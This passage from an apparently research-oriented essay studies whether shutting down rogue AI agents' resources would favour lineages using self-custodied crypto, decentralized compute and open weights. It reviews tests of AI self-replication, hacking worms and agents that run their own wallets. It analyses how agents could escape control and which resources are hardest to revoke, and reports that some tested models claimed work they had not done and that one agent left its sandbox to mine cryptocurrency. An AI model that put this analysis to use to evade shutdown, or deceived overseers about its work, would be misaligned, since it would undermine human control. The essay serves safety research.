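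An agent can choose a network without such functions, and even on a network that has them, its holdings may be too small to provoke a response. A thousand agents with $3,000 each would hold $3 million, about a third of the $9.4 million that Gnosis Chain, another network, recovered by changing its rules in December 2025. Elem and Talmon identified 601 technical exploits in which they thought an emergency power could in principle have applied, and people used one in only 130 of them. The people who run a network might be alarmed enough by a rogue AI to act whatever the sum, but none have yet faced that decision.

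Native coins protect an agent from the stablecoin issuer but can leave it more dependent on exchanges. A seller of computing power has to pay for electricity, usually in dollars or another national currency, and may need to sell the ether it receives. Exchanges know who their customers are and can refuse coins they trace to a particular wallet. If they did, the seller would have a reason to refuse the agent, even though the agent never had an account with an exchange. Marino and Juels point out that people who are content to hold stablecoins need exchanges less. An agent paying in stablecoins could therefore avoid much of this problem, but the issuer could then freeze its savings.

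Investigators also have to work out which wallets belong to the agent. Marino and Juels worry that a rogue AI that makes money through ordinary trading would look like any other trader, which is a real obstacle. But although the ledger omits names, it records every payment publicly. If a parent agent sends starting money to a hundred copies, anyone can see the hundred transfers, so investigators who identify one wallet have a good lead on the others.

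### The signature scheme under the wallet

Self-custody also depends on the mathematical assumption that nobody can work out a wallet's private key from public information or forge a signature without it. Anyone who found a way to do either could spend the coins, and the network would accept the payment as valid.

Signature schemes sometimes turn out weaker than their designers hoped. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that testing of unreleased models had revealed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so their statement is not evidence that crypto wallets are affected.

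A broken scheme would expose the coins of everyone who used it. This would not be revocation in the usual sense, because no one with authority over the wallet would be withdrawing anything. The network would have to adopt a new scheme, and owners would probably have to move their coins to new addresses. A lineage that still had a working agent could move its coins too, but a wallet whose agent had stopped would stay exposed.

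### Contracts that nobody can change

The best-known test of immutability came in June 2016, when an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. The attacker drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million. The network accepted the withdrawals as valid, and no company could reverse them. Ethereum's developers proposed a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that works only if the people who run its computers adopt it. Most adopted it in July, and the new rules moved the ether to a contract from which investors could claim refunds. A minority objected that this broke the promise of an unalterable ledger and kept the old rules. Their network became Ethereum Classic, where the fork did not affect the attacker's coins.

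Elem and Talmon take the fork to show that immutability depends on governance when enough is at stake. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* emphasizes that stopping one contract took a contested change to the entire network. These readings are compatible. A large enough group can revoke almost anything on a blockchain, but those who want the change have to persuade thousands of people with no particular interest in the case, and some may leave the network.

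The fork also depended on luck, because The DAO's rules locked the stolen ether for several weeks, which left time to argue about what to do. If the attacker had been able to sell it immediately, taking it back would have meant taking it from innocent buyers. An agent spends its money on servers and model use as it runs, so a fork a month later would recover little.

Most interventions are narrower than a fork. Many contracts give a few people keys that let them pause the contract or block an address. Elem and Talmon examined 52 interventions with verified timings. The median time to contain the problem was about 30 minutes when a few keyholders could act. Designated committees took 60 to 90 minutes, and decisions that needed a vote or broad agreement took days to weeks. Committees were slower than keyholders but had a higher containment rate, at 54% compared with 38%.

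Some powers also expire. Balancer, a trading service that runs on smart contracts, gave its developers a fixed period in which they could pause each new pool of funds. When an attacker struck in November 2025, the developers paused the pools whose period was still open but could not pause older ones with the same type of flaw. A contract's revocability can therefore change with age, so an assessment made at launch may not hold later.

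An agent that writes its own contract can leave out any power to pause it. The contract can then hold money and pay suppliers for as long as the network runs, even after the agent has stopped. But it can't replace the agent's large language model, which is far too big to run as a contract on an ordinary blockchain. It also gets no information about the outside world unless a service called an oracle supplies it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* expects control to move to such services. Oracles can withhold information, websites can stop listing the contract, and stablecoin issuers can freeze any of their coins it holds. The contract would still exist, but it might be of little use to the agent.

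### Machines, marketplaces and sealed chips

Decentralized compute is easier to revoke than a record on a blockchain. The record exists in thousands of copies, so losing one computer matters little, whereas a running agent depends on particular machines, each with an owner who can unplug it. The network helps the agent find another machine but doesn't stop an owner from unplugging the current one.

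*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes several such networks, including Akash, io.net and Theta, which rent out processors from providers around the world. Their machines usually communicate over the public internet, which slows jobs that need constant exchange between them, such as training a large model. Running a finished model is much less demanding, and the survey presents work that can tolerate short delays, such as reviewing documents, as a promising use for these networks. A queue of freelance jobs handled by an agent would fit that description.

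Theta advertised savings of 50–70% in late 2025, and Akash reported savings of 70–85% compared with Amazon's cloud service. If agents could rent machines at these prices, hosting that is harder to revoke would cost them less than ordinary hosting, and it would not impose on type U the growth penalty that the selection argument has to overcome. But these are the networks' own figures. The survey warns that a job may take longer on slower connections and calls for direct comparisons of total cost.

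Several parties have some power over an agent on such a network. The machine's owner can stop the copy running there. Whoever maintains the marketplace may be able to change its software or exclude a customer, depending on how it is built. According to the survey, many crypto projects are "decentralized in name only", so each network needs checking separately. A data center may also supply the building, power and connection. Large models need specialized chips, and if many providers keep theirs in the same few data centers, the operators of those data centers may have power over many otherwise independent providers.

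The agent also depends on the chipmaker if it uses a trusted execution environment to keep its secrets from the machine's owner. It has to trust that the manufacturer built the chip as promised and kept no copy of the chip's secret key. The survey adds that the hardware may have flaws.

Sealing the keys also creates a new way to lose them. If a wallet's private key exists only inside one chip, the agent permanently loses its money when the machine's owner wipes the machine or throws it away. The owner may revoke the money this way without ever learning that it existed. A lineage can avoid this loss by sharing the key among several sealed machines, but the protection might then fail at any of them.

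*Agent Inheritance Protocol* argues that responsibility for such an agent is spread across model providers, chipmakers, compute networks and the holders of their tokens, and that none of them can stop it. This is too strong for a single copy, since the machine's owner can stop it, but more accurate for a lineage whose copies run on many people's machines. According to Qu and colleagues, a lineage persists if it starts new copies faster than others take them down. An owner who unplugs one machine affects the takedown rate only slightly, while a marketplace that excludes the lineage as a customer, or a data center that finds twenty copies in one building, affects it much more.

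### Model access and open weights

The developer of a hosted model can refuse an agent's requests even if the agent pays in cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues mention intermediaries that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, but if an intermediary resells a commercial model, the model's developer can cut off the intermediary or ask it to drop a customer.

Open weights that an agent has already downloaded are probably the least revocable resource. The developer can withdraw the license or take down the download page, but existing copies still work, and no blacklist or vote can affect them. Even ether depends on a network that keeps accepting payments, while a model file on a disk doesn't depend on anyone's continued cooperation.

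A large open model is expensive for a single agent to run. According to the IC3 survey, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips are enough to serve DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, an agent with $3,000 would use up its savings in just under four days. A lineage could spread the cost by having its copies share one installation, which can serve many requests at once, but whoever owned those chips could then stop every copy together.

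A smaller model is easier to host. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters, like the one that copied itself in Palisade's tests, takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on a single large chip. More people own machines that can run a model of this size, so the agent could move more easily. But it would be less capable than agents that rent the best models, and would probably earn less. The choice of model therefore affects how easily others can revoke the agent's hosting as well as its model access.

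### Reputation that an agent can carry

A platform can remove a freelance profile, but it can't remove a record under ERC-8004, the standard for agent identities on Ethereum. According to the IC3 survey, this permanence probably doesn't solve the main problem, which is whether the record is accurate. Agents' descriptions of their own skills are self-interested. Other people's reviews help, but they may miss harms that are hard to trace, such as an agent leaking a customer's private data. The survey notes that many practical ways of making reputation reliable depend on trusting some authority. If customers rely on a particular auditor, that auditor can revoke the agent's standing by withdrawing its approval, even though the old record remains visible.

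One proposal in the survey replaces the auditor with a language model that inspects an agent's code inside a sealed chip and publishes a score. The score applies only to the exact version inspected. That suits a stable product, but an agent that rewrites its own code would need a new audit after each change, and a copy that differed from its parent could not simply use the parent's score.

A permanent record also ties years of a rogue agent's work to a single identity. If someone shows that this identity belongs to a rogue lineage, the agent can only start again under a new one, without the good reviews. So reputation seems revocable in practice whatever technology stores it, because its value depends on what other people believe.

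### Why the rates add up

An agent that needs money, hosting and a model stops when it loses any one of them. If the losses happen independently, its total revocation rate is the sum of the separate rates. In an example with invented numbers, an agent loses its money at a rate of 0.05 a week, its hosting at 0.08 and its model access at 0.10, for a total of 0.23. Moving the money into self-custody might cut the first rate by nine-tenths, to 0.005, but the total would fall by only about a fifth, to 0.185.

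The table adds two arrangements in which the agent runs its own open weights, which cuts its rate for model access to 0.01. The average survival time is one divided by the total rate.

| Arrangement | Money | Hosting | Model access | Total per week | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts throughout | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 4.3 weeks |
| Self-custody only | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.185 | 5.4 weeks |
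| Own open weights only | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 7.1 weeks |
| Self-custody and own open weights | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.095 | 10.5 weeks |

In the last row, hosting accounts for 84% of the remaining risk, so making the money or the model still safer would hardly reduce it. The hosting risk might also rise, because fewer people rent out machines that can run a large model. If the hosting rate rose from 0.08 to 0.12, the total would rise from 0.095 to 0.135. A type U lineage that multiplied at 0.12 a week before revocation would grow slowly at the lower total and shrink at the higher one.

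By these calculations, self-custody reduces a lineage's losses to revocation by 0.045 a week. If turning away customers who pay by card reduces its weekly growth by more than that, the lineage will grow more slowly than relatives that kept their bank accounts.

Losses may not be independent. A single investigation might lead a bank, a cloud company and a model provider to act in the same week. Suppose such joint actions occur at a rate of 0.05 and account for all the agent's losses of money, while hosting and model access are also lost separately at rates of 0.03 and 0.05. The total rate is then 0.13, and self-custody would not reduce it, because in each joint action the agent would keep its coins but still lose its server and model.

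The second complication favors self-custody. An agent that loses its server can buy another if it still has money and some part of the lineage is still running to spend it, so only losses that the lineage can't replace should count toward the total. If a cloud company and a bank tend to close accounts together, a surviving wallet might turn many hosting losses into short interruptions. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes an extreme version, in which an agent on decentralized infrastructure can go bankrupt but never dies, and restarts whenever somebody adds money to its wallet. That requires a network that keeps the agent's files while nobody is paying, and a machine that will run them afterward.

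Whether a well-prepared lineage survived would seem to depend mostly on hosting. Its money can be in native coins and its model can be a file that nobody can recall, but it needs a machine to use either, and every machine has an owner. For a persona replicator that depends on a commercial model, the model's provider matters at least as much as the host. Qureshi's claim is therefore strongest for money, the resource that does least on its own to keep an agent running. Whether decentralized compute lowers the rate at which agents lose hosting enough depends on how quickly providers find and remove them, which can't be determined from how an agent's software is built.

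### "Unstoppable" agents and the law

The IC3 survey defines an unstoppable autonomous agent as one that cannot be shut down. Such an agent might also have a wallet, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody might release it deliberately, perhaps maliciously, or an agent built for an ordinary service might escape and copy itself. The definition is strict, since an agent with an unfreezable wallet would not meet it if its host could still close its server and it had no replacement server.

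The survey leaves open how to reliably detect and shut down such agents on decentralized infrastructure, where no single party has the authority or ability to intervene. It calls for institutional as well as technical answers. That seems right, because several parties acting together may be able to withdraw a resource that none of them could withdraw alone. The DAO fork needed the support of most of a network, while shutting down a lineage might take only one exchange, a compute marketplace and a few data centers. They would have to agree on the agent's identity and act before it moved.

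Existing law covers some uses of cryptocurrency more than others. In 2013 FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau responsible for rules against money laundering, classed exchangers and administrators of virtual currency as money transmitters, which gives them legal duties that users don't have. Regulation has therefore applied mainly where people change crypto into ordinary money or back. An agent that holds its own keys and pays other agents directly can operate without making such exchanges.

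Prosecutors have tried to extend the law's reach. The American case against Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, rests on 2019 FinCEN guidance that classed services that disguise the source of coins as money transmitters. The Netherlands prosecuted another developer, Alexey Pertsev. According to the survey, the legal argument depends on whether someone kept the service running as a business, rather than on who first wrote the unchangeable contracts. If an agent pays for, sets up and runs services by itself, it is not obvious who the operator is. The person who launched it may have done nothing since, and a court cannot fine or imprison software. The survey finds it unclear whom enforcement would reach if no human directs the agent's payments.

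Companies that supply the agent can often act without settling that question. A cloud company's terms of service usually let it close an account over what the account did, whoever was behind it. The position of a small provider on a decentralized network is less clear. As Marino and Juels point out, automatic payment through a smart contract lets people sell computing power without knowing who is buying it, so a seller may not know that the customer is an AI.

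## Laboratory tests of which resources AI agents can obtain and keep

Researchers have tested which resources AI agents can obtain by placing them in sealed networks, with imitation companies or deliberately vulnerable machines, and telling them to get what they needed. Because the agents were following instructions, the tests mostly measure ability and reveal little about what an agent would do unprompted.

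### Wallets, cloud accounts and identity checks

The UK's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, the broadest of these tests, in April 2025. It divides autonomous replication into four abilities: getting a model's weights, starting copies on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the new computers without coming back under human control. Its 20 families of tasks range from creating a bitcoin wallet and sending a payment to building a control system for a network of machines. Where possible, the agents dealt with simulated cloud providers and payment companies.

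AISI tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks. In 15 families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but on the hardest versions of the tasks this fell to nine. The measure is lenient, since a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts meets it. That may be reasonable for opening a cloud account, where a failed attempt does little harm, but an agent that fails nine times to steal a model's weights will probably have alerted somebody.

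The models could navigate the websites of computing providers, choose a suitably sized server and handle cryptocurrency transactions. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a simple know-your-customer check, which required a selfie and a matching identity document. They also struggled to set up copies that kept running and to get past the more realistic protections around model weights.

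So the models could handle money that no bank can freeze, but they would have had trouble opening a bank account without human help. If rogue agents had appeared in 2025, many would probably have held cryptocurrency from the start because banks would not have accepted them. Type U money would then have had a high share before anyone revoked anything. Hosting would have been different because the same models were good at renting ordinary servers, which a cloud company can close.

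This difference may not have lasted. AISI expected agents to score substantially higher on the identity check because better image generators had come out after its tests. More agents might then pass banks' identity checks and start with accounts that the banks could later close.

The scores could also be too low. Some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, some skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical, and others reported work they had not done. AISI tested the steps separately. It treats failure as evidence that a model cannot replicate, but it does not treat success on every step as proof that the model can. Passing a task also does not show how long an agent would keep a server once somebody wanted it back, which limits what the tests can show about the selection argument.

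### Machines that belong to someone else

An agent that breaks into a computer does not have to pay for it or pass an identity check. Early replication tests did not include break-ins. The essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* reviews an experiment at Fudan University in which two open models with about 70 billion parameters made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The models copied themselves only to a separate file system, which is much easier than obtaining a new machine, and the essay also identifies gaps in the statistics.

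Palisade's May 2026 study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether agents could break into other machines and copy themselves there. The researchers gave agents access to machines with four kinds of planted security flaws. An agent had to find the flaw, get in, transfer a model and the software that turns it into an agent, and start a working copy. The open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B copied itself in 6–19% of attempts. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single data-center chip, succeeded in 33%. Copies could then attack another machine.

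The study's highest figures are for a different task, in which models installed copies of Qwen instead of themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Palisade used Qwen's weights as a substitute because Claude and GPT have no access to their own, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish these models' weights.

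Installing another model is a weaker form of replication because the copy doesn't inherit its parent's abilities. Claude may succeed four times in five, but the Qwen agent it installs has to make the next break-in itself, and Qwen's success rates were between 6% and 33%. Replication that began with Claude would therefore slow down sharply after one generation.

The copy would also be harder to stop than its parent, because Anthropic can refuse a Claude agent's requests at any time but nobody can recall the Qwen weights on the second machine. If agents with revocable model access often made copies whose access could not be revoked, type U would become more common even if bans had no effect on which lineages survived. This would be a form of switching that happens at the moment of copying.

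Outside experts thought the result less dramatic than the headlines. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the attack as a series of fairly standard intrusion steps against machines full of known weaknesses. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, called it "a worm with a planner attached". (A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another.)

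Casanova-Mazet put the weights at about 119 gigabytes, which would take roughly 26 hours to send over a ten-megabit connection. A transfer that large would probably attract attention on a well-monitored company network. Watkins thought copying a leading model this way was currently infeasible because of the computing resources it would need.

An agent would not need to send a large file to a computer that already had a language model installed. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, describes proof-of-concept malware that used a model already on the target computer and no outside infrastructure. Few computers come with a model and a chip powerful enough to run it, so the technique was limited to high-end workstations and a new class of PCs with AI hardware. The agent would not depend on a model provider or cloud company to keep running, but the machine's owner could still disconnect it.

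The experts' reservations about the test machines seem sound, and they limit what anyone can infer about real networks. Palisade built a public simulator of how such agents might spread, but The Decoder notes that it assumes break-ins would work as well in the real world as in the laboratory. The experts' reservations about the agents' ability may become outdated sooner. According to Casanova-Mazet, Anthropic's best result on the task rose from 6% to 81% within twelve months, and OpenAI's from 0% to 33%. AISI's scores date from April 2025, before most of that improvement.

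### A worm that finds its own computing power

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested how far such copying could spread across a network. Their worm used an open model small enough to run on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that most AI models need. It called no commercial model, so no provider could have cut it off. The researchers ran the worm 15 times in a sealed imitation of a company network with 33 virtual machines, leaving it alone for seven days each time.

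On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4 of them. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first. The worm worked out a separate attack for each machine, whereas older worms carried a fixed set of attacks that owners could stop by repairing the few flaws involved. It was also tested on three extra machines with flaws that became public only after its model was trained. Once it could read the published warnings about those flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

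According to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and the agent then started a copy in 88% of those cases, so about 39% of attempts produced a copy. Five independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one copy 91% of the time, so a lineage with many copies can tolerate many failed attempts. Some machines must have been much harder than average, though, because around 13 of the 33 still had no copy after a week.

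Only five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines. Copies of the worm on the other machines are designed to send their requests to a copy that has a GPU, and to try another if that one becomes unavailable. The paper concludes that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not stop the worm. This seems too strong, because a worm can spread to hundreds of machines and still depend on the few owners with suitable chips. If the owners of all the GPU machines cleaned them at the same time, the remaining copies would have nowhere to send their requests, unless the worm also had GPUs on another network.

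The researchers also did not run the complete system for a week. They had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several copies of the network at once, so in the main trials the worm's reasoning ran on their own shared pool of GPUs. In a separate test, the worm tried 32 times to set up its model on a GPU machine it had taken over, and succeeded 68.8% of the time. The evidence that the worm can spread therefore comes from different runs than the evidence that it can supply itself with computing power.

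Every machine on the test network had at least one planted flaw, and the network had no active defenses. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find rare weak machines among well-protected ones or survive active defenders. Their results are closer to a measurement of growth without revocation. They expect that surviving copies could reinfect a cleaned machine, which would turn many removals into short interruptions, but nobody cleaned any machines during these trials.

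### Television boxes

Data-center GPUs are expensive, and their owners have good reason to watch them. Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied cheap household devices instead. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they concluded from several separate experiments that small models might be months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

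In one test, an agent running on a model with nine billion parameters had to get a language model working on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, identifies the agent's model as Qwen3.5-9B and the model it installed as Llama-3.1-8B. So here too, the agent was installing a model other than its own.

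In another experiment, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Google's Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, so they split the model across the 15 boxes. It produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 43 minutes, and a freelance job that needed 100,000 tokens would take three days. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could take them over.

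The only test of the whole process used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Nolan reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026) that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open model to complete every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

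GLM-5.2 installed a model with eight billion parameters, which was far too weak to replace it as the attacker. If GLM-5.2 had to direct every new infection, somebody would still have to host it, and that host could stop the spread. The claim that nobody could shut such a replicator down at a central point applies to a future in which the small model carries out every step of the attack itself.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, whom Nolan quotes, also objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were instructed to spread, and that access to the target machines was "deliberately left unauthenticated", so the agents needed no password. Kurtzer is right that this test provides little evidence about whether agents can break into machines. It provides more evidence about whether an agent that already has access can get a model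 running on unfamiliar, low-powered hardware, which other intrusion tests have studied less.

When small models left notes for later copies, success at the installation task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, with no change to the weights. A lineage that loses most of its members to revocation could keep this advantage as long as one copy survived with the notes.

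Seized devices offer a lineage very little computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, compares them with Kimwolf, a network of over two million hijacked devices, mostly cheap TV boxes. An AI lineage that took over that many devices would have about the power of 40 Nvidia H100 chips. Renting the same power would cost $1,920 a day at $2 per chip per hour, the price assumed earlier for DeepSeek-R1. An agent with $3,000 in its wallet could therefore rent it for about a day and a half without hijacking any devices.

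The devices are also unreliable. If one of the 15 boxes goes offline, the model is missing a piece until the lineage replaces the box. If each box had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of disappearing in a given week because its owner unplugs it, resets it or throws it away, all 15 would last the week only 46% of the time. Spare copies of each piece would help but would require more boxes.

Growth could make up for these losses. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double within days. If it doubled every three days, one device would become two million in about nine weeks. To stop growth at that speed, owners and internet providers would have to remove around 80% of infected devices every week. These figures assume an endless supply of easy targets, and growth would slow as they ran out.

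Some parties have power over many of the devices at once, even though there is no central point to shut off. A spreading model would send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, and Stanciuc notes that internet providers could detect this and quarantine the affected customers. Each provider could act only on its own network, so a lineage spread over many countries would survive one provider's quarantine. However, it could not negotiate with that provider or switch to another.

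### Seized machines rather than owned assets

Side by side, the tests show where the evidence for hard-to-revoke resources comes from.

| Test | What the agents obtained | Who could withdraw it outside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Simulated cloud servers and cryptocurrency | The cloud company for servers; no single party for coins |
| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* | A machine with a planted flaw, running Qwen | The machine's owner or the operator of its network |
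| Guan and colleagues | Many machines on a weak network, including some with GPUs | Each owner; for copies without a GPU, also the owners of the GPU machines |
| Zhou and Freeman | Imitation household devices running a small model | Each owner; an internet provider for its own customers |

In the last three tests, the agents avoided depending on a central company by using machines without permission, so they did not need to earn or spend anything. None of the four tested the whole arrangement that Qureshi had in mind, in which an agent earns cryptocurrency, keeps it in self-custody and uses it to rent decentralized compute for its copies. Only AISI's tests involved assets that an agent could own, and they covered the steps of this arrangement separately.

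The tests give little support to the idea that bans on ordinary accounts would produce lineages of agents that earn their own money and hold it in their own wallets, because no one has shown such a lineage covering its costs. They give more support to the idea that bans could leave behind lineages that behave like malware, because losing a cloud account is only a setback for an agent that can already break into computers.

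The two kinds of lineage would face different limits. An agent with a wallet needs customers, and the main drawback of making its resources unrevocable is lost business. An agent on seized machines needs a supply of weak computers and has to work with slow hardware and frequent losses. *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic advises making systems harder for replicators to enter, while preparing for a world where "they are here to stay". Better security on TV boxes would slow every lineage that relies on them but would not affect an agent that rents its servers.

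A lineage could also combine the two, using computers taken without consent to earn money for better hosting than a TV box provides. Live Science mentions an experimental agent, from scientists linked to Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

The intrusion tests also provide little evidence about persona replicators. A useful test would have to measure how long they could keep finding a model provider willing to serve them.

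### An experiment on selection under revocation

No test has yet let lineages with different resources compete while someone revoked those resources. Existing tests measure parts of a lineage's growth rate, such as how often an attempt to start a copy succeeds, but none reports how quickly revocation removes copies. Checking the formula for when type U gains share requires both the growth rate and the removal rate.

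A contained simulation could measure both without real break-ins or copying of weights. The agents would run on the researchers' own computers, in an imitation economy where customers post jobs for play money. Agents would pay for hosting and model use from their earnings. A "copy" would be a new agent that receives its parent's text files and part of the parent's balance. Type R agents would start with a bank account, a cloud account and a strong hosted model, any of which a simulated company could cancel. Type U agents would start with simulated coins, a choice of small hosting providers and a weaker model of their own.

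The researchers would first run the economy with no revocation, forbid agents to change type, and measure how much faster type R grew than type U. They would use this difference in the formula to predict the revocation rate for type R at which type U starts to gain share, which was 0.20 in the earlier invented example. They would write down the prediction, then test it in new runs with type R's revocation rate set to 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50.

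The experiment would need repeated runs because small populations change a lot by chance. With 100 agents of each type and a revocation rate of 0.25 for type R, selection should raise the logarithm of the ratio by 0.5 over ten simulated weeks. Random variation in births and shutdowns would typically move it by about 0.26 in either direction, so a single run would be hard to interpret. Averaging ten runs would reduce that variation to about 0.08.

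In some runs, experimenters should remove the same number of agents each week but choose them at random. Type R should then keep its lead. If type U gained share anyway, the cause would be something other than unequal revocation, such as the model tending to suggest crypto wallets when it writes a copy's instructions.

Other runs would cancel only money, only hosting, or all three resources together. If most of the risk comes from losing hosting, as the earlier arithmetic suggests, freezing bank accounts should give agents with cryptocurrency little advantage as long as cloud companies keep closing everyone's servers. The researchers could also include lineages that run on hijacked machines without letting any agent attack anything. The simulator would grant a machine in 39% of attempts, the rate from Guan and colleagues' worm, and take machines away at a rate the researchers chose.

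Later runs would let agents switch resources. The simulator would record every agent's parent and every change of resource, so the researchers could work out how much of type U's gain came from survival and how much from switching. They could announce bans to all the agents in half of the runs and keep them secret in the rest. If type U grew faster only after announcements, the agents would be reacting to news of the bans.

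To test whether bans raise the number of type U agents and not only their share, the researchers would run the economy once with all agents competing for the same customers and once with separate customers for each type. If banning type R agents raised the number of type U agents only when the two types shared customers, that would be evidence of competitive release.

Agents might behave differently if they realized the economy was a simulation, as some did in AISI's tests. Running simple scripted agents under the same rules would help show which results depend on the language model. The researchers would also need to contain the agents. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, the agent sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure, so the team enforced limits on it from outside the virtual machines and checked its logs against independent evidence. They also withheld details that could help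 someone build a worm. A selection experiment would need similar care because its detailed results could include a ranking of which combinations of resources last longest.

Such an experiment could test the formula and the effects of switching and crowding, but the cost of using resources that cannot be revoked would still depend on the prices and customers that the researchers chose. They could replace some of those guesses with records from agents that already trade with their own wallets.

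## Agents already running with their own money

People have released AI agents with real wallets since at least 2024. Most of these agents have a known human operator, so they are not rogue AI, but they deal with the customers, prices and account bans that laboratory tests only simulate.

Programs that pay for their own copies are older than language-model agents. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes agents, first written up in 2022, that ran entirely on Ethereum. Each agent sold tokens linked to pictures of itself and made a slightly altered copy once it had earned enough ether. The blockchain ran all their code, so they didn't depend on a server or a model provider that could cut them off. Later agents combine a wallet with a language model, which lets them do work those programs couldn't, such as writing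 an article or fixing a bug, but they need a host and a model.

### Truth Terminal

The AI researcher Andy Ayrey created Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted provocative and absurd messages on the social network X, as performance art. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports that the chatbot asked the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for money and received $50,000 in bitcoin. GOAT, a memecoin linked to the chatbot, reached a valuation of $1 billion in December 2024. Memecoins are crypto tokens whose prices depend almost entirely on publicity. The valuation greatly overstates what the agent could have spent, because selling a large holding would have pushed the price down.

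Truth Terminal's income depended on its fame on one platform, X. X could have suspended its account, which would have left the coins in its wallet but cut off its main way of attracting more. Qu and colleagues call Truth Terminal a partial form of self-sovereign agent and note that most agents of this kind still have a single source of income, usually a memecoin. Truth Terminal left no line of copies to study, but its success led developers to build ElizaOS, free software for making similar agents, which the next experiment used.

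### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. Phala rents out sealed computing environments, called trusted execution environments, in exchange for cryptocurrency, and each Spore.fun agent ran in one. A new agent issued its own memecoin on the Solana blockchain, opened an account on X and promoted the coin there. It paid Phala's rental fees from its own treasury. If its tokens reached a total value of $500,000, it could produce successors. If they didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, it was supposed to destroy itself and leave any remaining money to a common treasury.

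Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts that the founding agent made on X between January and April 2025, about 94% of them replies. They also traced token launches, prices and payments on Solana, and interviewed the core developers twice, for an hour each time.

The founder of the Spore.fun lineage produced two successors, Adam and Eve, which averaged three successors each. The six agents in the third generation averaged 0.67 successors, and the four in the fourth averaged 0.25, so the fifth generation had only one agent. A lineage shrinks when this average stays below one. On 18 May 2025, only the founder was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Hu and Rong describe no agent that stopped because a company closed its server or account.

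Lack of income therefore seems to be the main reason agents stopped, although the developers' rules were harsher than ordinary bankruptcy. An agent with enough money for another month of hosting would still have had to stop at the deadline if its coin was unpopular. But the deadline can't explain every case. At least three of the 13 successors must have reached $500,000, because the second, third and fourth generations all produced successors, and those three had also stopped by May. The most likely reason is that buyers lost interest. Hu and Rong mention a "meme-coin winter" but do not give a cause for each agent.

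Automated traders known as snipers did some of the damage. Blockchain payments are public, so they could watch the wallets that paid for new launches. When a parent launched a successor's coin, the snipers bought up the initial supply almost instantly, leaving little for ordinary buyers.

The developers responded by rewriting the launch procedure. One version spread the money over seven possible launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least. A later version tested several coins and published an address only when the early buying looked normal. The lineage might have ended sooner without this help, so its evolution was partly shaped by people.

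Successors inherited a file of settings but not their parent's audience, so each had to build a following for a new coin. The design allowed details of the settings, such as how often to post, to change at random. Adam and Eve had identical settings and the same language model, but their memories of conversations on X soon differed. Adam posted that its successors should have no features for human interaction, while Eve welcomed suggestions from people. Tong then planned different rules for their descendants. Adam's would launch without protection from snipers, and Eve's would accept proposals from the community and set aside fixed shares of their money for running costs.

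The two branches would manage money differently, but their resources would be equally easy to take away. Every Spore.fun agent held its own wallet, rented computing from Phala and depended on X for attention. Because the experiment had no type R branch for comparison, it could not show whether revocation favors type U.

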